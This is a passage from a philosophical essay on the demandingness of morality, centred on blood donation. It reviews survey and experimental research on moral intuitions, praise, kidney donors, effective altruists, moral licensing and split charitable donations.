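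The teacher can also defend herself with Snelling's argument from free riding. If she owes a contribution to the blood supply in particular, other things are not equal, so Pummer's principle doesn't imply that she acts wrongly. McMahan's argument about losers helps her only when blood stocks are low.

The conditional duty is much easier to accept as a guide to how people should give blood. A donor who could come just as easily in August as in October, and doesn't mind which, ought to choose August if the service is short then, since the time and discomfort are the same and the blood is more likely to matter. She has no more excuse for choosing October than Parfit's rescuer has for saving only one arm, although she gives up far less by donating than he does by rescuing.

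## What people judge and what donors do, 2014 to 2026

Murphy's remark that nearly everyone finds extreme demands absurd is partly a claim about how people react, so researchers can test it by asking them. They can also test the common worry that people who habitually compare blood donations with bed nets will stop doing small kindnesses. Studies since 2014 bear on both, though few tested exactly the choice Ruth faces.

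### How many people share the intuition?

The psychologist Martin Bruder and the philosopher Attila Tanyi treated line 2 of the objection, that the demand is unreasonable, as a prediction about what people will say. In the first experiment in their *Overdemanding Consequentialism?* (2014), 143 students and staff at a German university each read one of four stories. In one, a newly qualified engineer can go to Africa to build an orphanage that nobody else will build, or take a job a friend offers at home. Depending on the version, the job was ordinary, very well paid, the engineer's dream job, or both very well paid and a dream job. After each version, people said what they would do, what was the thing to do overall, and what morality demanded.

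The more attractive the job, the more people thought the engineer should take it. But averaged over the four stories, fewer than half said the person should choose the selfish option, even when helping required the greatest sacrifice. The highest share choosing it was 63 per cent, in a story where an heir could either give away an inheritance or use it to buy the house they had wanted since childhood.

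Some people who chose the selfish option also thought that morality required the other one. Like Wolf, they seem to have believed that moral reasons don't always override other reasons, which isn't an objection to consequentialism as a theory of what morality requires. Once Bruder and Tanyi set those people aside, fewer than 28 per cent sided with the demandingness objection in the most demanding versions.

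Tanyi and Bruder (2014), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, repeated the exercise with 1,001 people who matched the German population in age, gender and education. In one of their eight stories, a freezing homeless person asks for money for a jacket, and you have no cash but are wearing a jacket yourself. In one version your jacket cost €30 and means nothing to you, and in another it cost €180 and is your favourite. In the most demanding versions of the stories, fewer than 55 per cent thought they had more reason to look after themselves, and fewer than 29 per cent both thought this and denied that morality demanded the sacrifice. These figures exclude two stories in which hardly anyone took the selfish side, so if anything they overstate support for the objection. People with the least schooling were slightly more likely to resist the demands, by about 45 per cent to 40. Researchers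 have found around 90 per cent agreement on some other moral questions, and Tanyi and Bruder concluded that no comparable intuition supports the objection.

In another experiment, 357 people, mostly young and nearly all qualified for university, divided €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, knowing that one participant's decision would be carried out. Bruder and Tanyi made the money harder to give up by asking some people to list three things they could buy with it and telling some that they had earned it in a guessing task. People in the most demanding condition thought it reasonable to keep a little under €60 and said they would keep €67.50. On average, participants thought morality allowed them to keep only about €26.

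These results count against the idea that almost everybody finds heavy demands absurd, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Each story offered only two answers, with no option to say that either would be all right. Somebody who thought that giving away the jacket was kind but optional still had to pick one, and may well have picked the kinder, so the stories could hardly detect a belief in acts beyond duty. Each story also contained a single request, whereas the difficulty Cullity and Timmerman raise comes from repeated requests. Finally, every story set helping against the agent's own interests, and Bruder and Tanyi did not ask whether it is wrong to help a little when you could help a lot. Their results therefore bear on Ruth's newspaper but not on her choice between the blood and the wage.

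### A kidney, a leg and a child with leukaemia

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) asked directly about duties to give parts of the body. Their paper, *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, on which people rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The scale separates impartial beneficence, which is concern for everyone's good whoever they are, from instrumental harm, which is willingness to hurt some people in order to help more. Psychologists had tended to treat the two as one attitude.

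One of the five statements about impartial beneficence is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure, since we need only one to be healthy. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* lists another, that a person must sacrifice a leg if nothing else will save someone's life in an emergency. Arthur used examples like these to make Singer's principle look ridiculous. Yet two samples of online workers gave the five statements average scores of 3.75 and 3.65, just below the neutral 4. These averages could combine strong agreement with strong disagreement, and they don't show how people rated the kidney statement in particular. Still, scores this close to neutral would be surprising if nearly everyone found such duties absurd.

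Beverley and Beebe, in *Blood is Thick but Unique Ability is Thicker*, asked 240 people about a four-year-old with leukaemia who will die without a bone marrow transplant. Respondents agreed strongly that a parent raising the child had a responsibility to donate. Their average answer was neutral for a matching stranger on the other side of the country, and no different for a man whose donated sperm had been used to conceive the child. In a second study, people held the sperm donor responsible only when he was one of the few who could help.

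That result suggests that people judge a refusal to help less harshly when somebody else could step in, an excuse that Ruth has and David Shimp did not. If the respondents are typical, people may blame Shimp more because he was the only one able to help than because he was a relative.

Survey results have limited bearing on the argument. A premise won't persuade people who reject it, and for philosophers who treat intuitions as evidence, wide agreement strengthens that evidence. But *Defusing the Demandingness Objection* argues that the things that cause people to find moral demands excessive are unreliable guides, in which case even a 90 per cent majority would prove little. Equally, the figure of 29 per cent gives consequentialists little support, because the minority may be right. Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the demands of consequentialism*, describes a stalemate in which critics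 rely on the intuition and consequentialists discount it. They disagree about how much any intuition should count in ethics, which a larger survey would not settle.

### Praise and what it implies

The two-answer format hid acts beyond duty, but other psychologists have looked for them. In the first of six studies in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* (2024), Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro asked 150 Americans to name one act that was a duty and one that went beyond it, and to rate both from 1 to 7. People thought the act beyond duty deserved more praise (5.5 against 3.8) and that omitting it deserved less blame (3.3 against 4.8). So ordinary people use the category that Urmson found missing from moral theory.

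They draw the line less sharply than Heyd does. When asked whether people should do the act they had themselves placed beyond duty, they gave it 5.3 out of 7, and the blame score of 3.3 was well above 1, which meant no blame. This looks like the middle ground that Driver and Calhoun described. When the duties they listed involved other people, those people were nearly always close family. The acts beyond duty mostly helped strangers or people in general, as Ruth's blood and her wage would.

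The later experiments give some support to Snelling's complaint that praising blood donors makes giving seem optional. Anderson and colleagues asked 1,146 people to imagine visiting a foreign country where they, or somebody else, help an elderly man with his bags. When a bystander praised another person for helping, participants guessed that 51 per cent of the locals would do the same, compared with 62 per cent when the bystander said nothing. Praise also made helping seem less required and less expected.

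A separate study bears on whether praise makes people help less. In it, 440 people read about a player in a money game who kept $6 and gave away $4. They predicted that he would give about $4 next time if an observer had praised him or made no judgment, and $4.49 if the observer had scolded him. These are predictions about an imaginary player, not decisions about giving blood, so a blood service would be rash to drop its thank-you films because of them.

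### What kidney donors do besides

If doing one large good thing made people feel entitled to skip small ones, non-directed kidney donors would probably show it. In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022) preregistered their predictions and compared 61 of these donors with 58 people of similar age, sex, race and education. The donors scored 4.60 on impartial beneficence, and the comparison group scored 3.98. The difference remained when the researchers left out the statement about kidneys, which donors were likely to agree with. The donors were no more willing than the comparison group to harm one person to help several, and they cared just as much about loyalty to their own group.

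Amormino and colleagues also cite earlier research in which such donors gave blood, volunteered and shared money with strangers more than other people did. For them, at least, giving a kidney doesn't seem to replace smaller gifts. The researchers think the same concern for people who are suffering probably motivates all of this help, since the donors had helped in many ways over their lives, but the operation may instead have made them more generous.

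Few of these donors reasoned their way to donating as Kravinsky and Croy did. In interviews, they more often called the decision quick and natural, and one described it as "an instant no-brainer". Kravinsky may also be unusual in having hidden his operation from his wife. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* studied kidney donors and the person closest to each of them, and found what its title states.

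The evidence on blood donors is older. *Giving Blood*, a 1992 article by Andre and Velasquez, describes a survey that Ernie Lightman sent to nearly 2,000 voluntary donors. People tended to start because a clinic was convenient or they had heard an appeal, and a sense of duty became more important as they kept giving. Several other studies found that active blood donors were more likely than non-donors to volunteer or give to charity.

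Singer would have predicted this, since he told Arrow that altruism grows with use. But people with a strong sense of duty are also the most likely to keep donating, so regular donors might look dutiful even if giving had changed nobody. Either way, the surveys give no sign that blood donors treat donating as a reason to do nothing else.

### Effective altruists and organ donors compared

Kidney donors mostly don't calculate, so a better test of whether calculation makes people less kind would include people who do. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 people who called themselves effective altruists, 65 who had given an organ to a stranger, and 176 similar people who fitted neither description. The effective altruists reported giving 15.6 per cent of their income, the organ donors 10.5 per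 cent and the comparison group 3.7 per cent.

The effective altruists also reported about 2.7 times as much volunteering as the comparison group, and the organ donors about 2.4 times as much. The difference between the effective altruists and the organ donors was small enough to be chance. So the people who had thought most about impact had not given up volunteering, although Yudkowsky's example of the lawyer favours paid work over volunteering.

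The figures are self-reported, and Law and colleagues recruited effective altruists through the movement's online channels and Singer's Twitter account, which probably reached the keenest members. The survey also counted volunteering of every kind, so some of those hours may have gone to the movement's own projects rather than to soup kitchens.

Among the effective altruists, however, those who scored higher on measures of reasoning reported giving a smaller share of their income and volunteering less. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may sometimes make people dwell on what else their money could do. Critics of effective altruism fear much the same thing, but the group as a whole still gave and volunteered far more than ordinary people, and the correlation could have other causes.

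The organ donors agreed less than the general public with statements about putting effectiveness first. But in sixteen choices between a more and a less effective charity, they picked the more effective one more often than the public did, as did the effective altruists. The stakes were small, since only one choice per person counted and it was worth a dollar.

In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) report the same people's answers to questions about their values. Both groups of altruists cared more than the comparison group about strangers, outsiders and stigmatised people. The organ donors cared about friends and family as much as the comparison group did, but the effective altruists expressed less concern for them than either other group. The effective altruists also expressed about a standard deviation more support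 for harming a few to help many, and placed less moral value on reciprocity, the idea that people should return the benefits they receive.

That last result matters for Snelling's argument from free riding. If effective altruists care less about reciprocity, they will find the argument less persuasive, and those who give blood are more likely to need another reason to do so.

### Does one good deed excuse the next?

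A commenter on the 2017 post about blood wanted effective altruists to guard against moral licensing, in which people use one good deed to excuse themselves from others. The evidence for this effect has not held up well. In 2009 the psychologists Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin asked students to write a short story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, and then invited them to give to charity. Students who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, while those who used neutral words gave $2.71. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to reproduce the results, the last time with 940 people, and reported in 2014 that all three attempts had failed.

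In 2015, Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies of licensing and found a modest average effect, about a third of a standard deviation. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that studies finding little or no effect were less likely to be published. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method gave an effect about half as large and another gave none.

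Some people may skip a blood donation session because they gave to a malaria charity that week. But in the typical experiment, somebody spends a few minutes recalling or performing one good act, which is very weak evidence about a person who has given a tenth of her income for years. The surveys of kidney donors, blood donors and effective altruists are closer to that case, and in all of them people who help in one way tend to help in others. The surveys don't show that one kind of help causes another, and each person's time and money are still limited, but they make it hard to believe that different kinds of help mainly compete.

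### Splitting the gift

Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, studied how people divide donations between charities. Most people prefer a charity they feel attached to, even after learning that another would do far more good. They had some people give everything either to their favourite charity or to a highly effective one that experts recommended, and let others also split the money between the two. The option to split raised the total going to the effective charities by 76 per cent. Offering to add money to the donation, with more added the larger the share given to the effective charity, raised that total by a further 55 per cent.

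Caviola and Greene then built a donation website on this principle, which raised more than $1.5 million in its first fourteen months. They found no sign that the option to split made people less willing to give, although the favourite charities presumably lost some money from donors who would otherwise have given them everything.

This is encouraging for Daniel and his sponsored run. Many people in his position apparently don't feel that they must choose between loyalty to the hospice and concern for children at risk of malaria, and would happily put both on the form. The experiments don't show whether splitting the money is morally permissible. But even a strict maximiser designing the form should include an option to split donations, because more money reaches the nets when donors have that option.

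### How people see a helper who calculates

Defenders of small acts sometimes add that people distrust anyone who works out whom to help. There is some truth in this. Law and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that many people disapprove of the kind of giving effective altruists promote and impose social penalties on those who practise it. They also note that nobody has yet established whether real effective altruists lose friends over it.

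Jim Everett and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, ran four studies with 2,086 people. Participants clearly distrusted a person who would harm one individual to save several. They reacted more mildly to someone who would put strangers' greater need ahead of family. They were less keen to have that person as a friend or spouse, but no less keen to have them as a political leader. People seem to be put off by the thought that they themselves might come second. Someone who gives blood, or who sends an hour's wage to Congo after meeting her obligations to her family, gives them no reason to worry about that.

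People are also suspicious of helpers who don't calculate. Zuchowski, Mamode and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Staff Attitudes Towards Unspecified Kidney Donors in the United Kingdom*, report interviews from 2016 with 59 staff at six British transplant centres. One thought giving a kidney to a stranger was no different in principle from giving blood. Others doubted that anybody donates a kidney to a stranger purely for the stranger's good, and assumed donors gain some private validation from it. British centres assess the mental health of everyone who offers a kidney to a stranger, but the assessment is optional for people who offer one to a relative. Yet one interviewee remembered a man who came in to donate to a relative and said he didn't want to do it and was there only because his sister had told him to come.

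The staff's worries about people donating kidneys to strangers were understandable when few had done so. In 2025 King's College London reported a study that followed British donors over time and found that people who give a kidney to a stranger do as well afterwards as people who give one to somebody they love.
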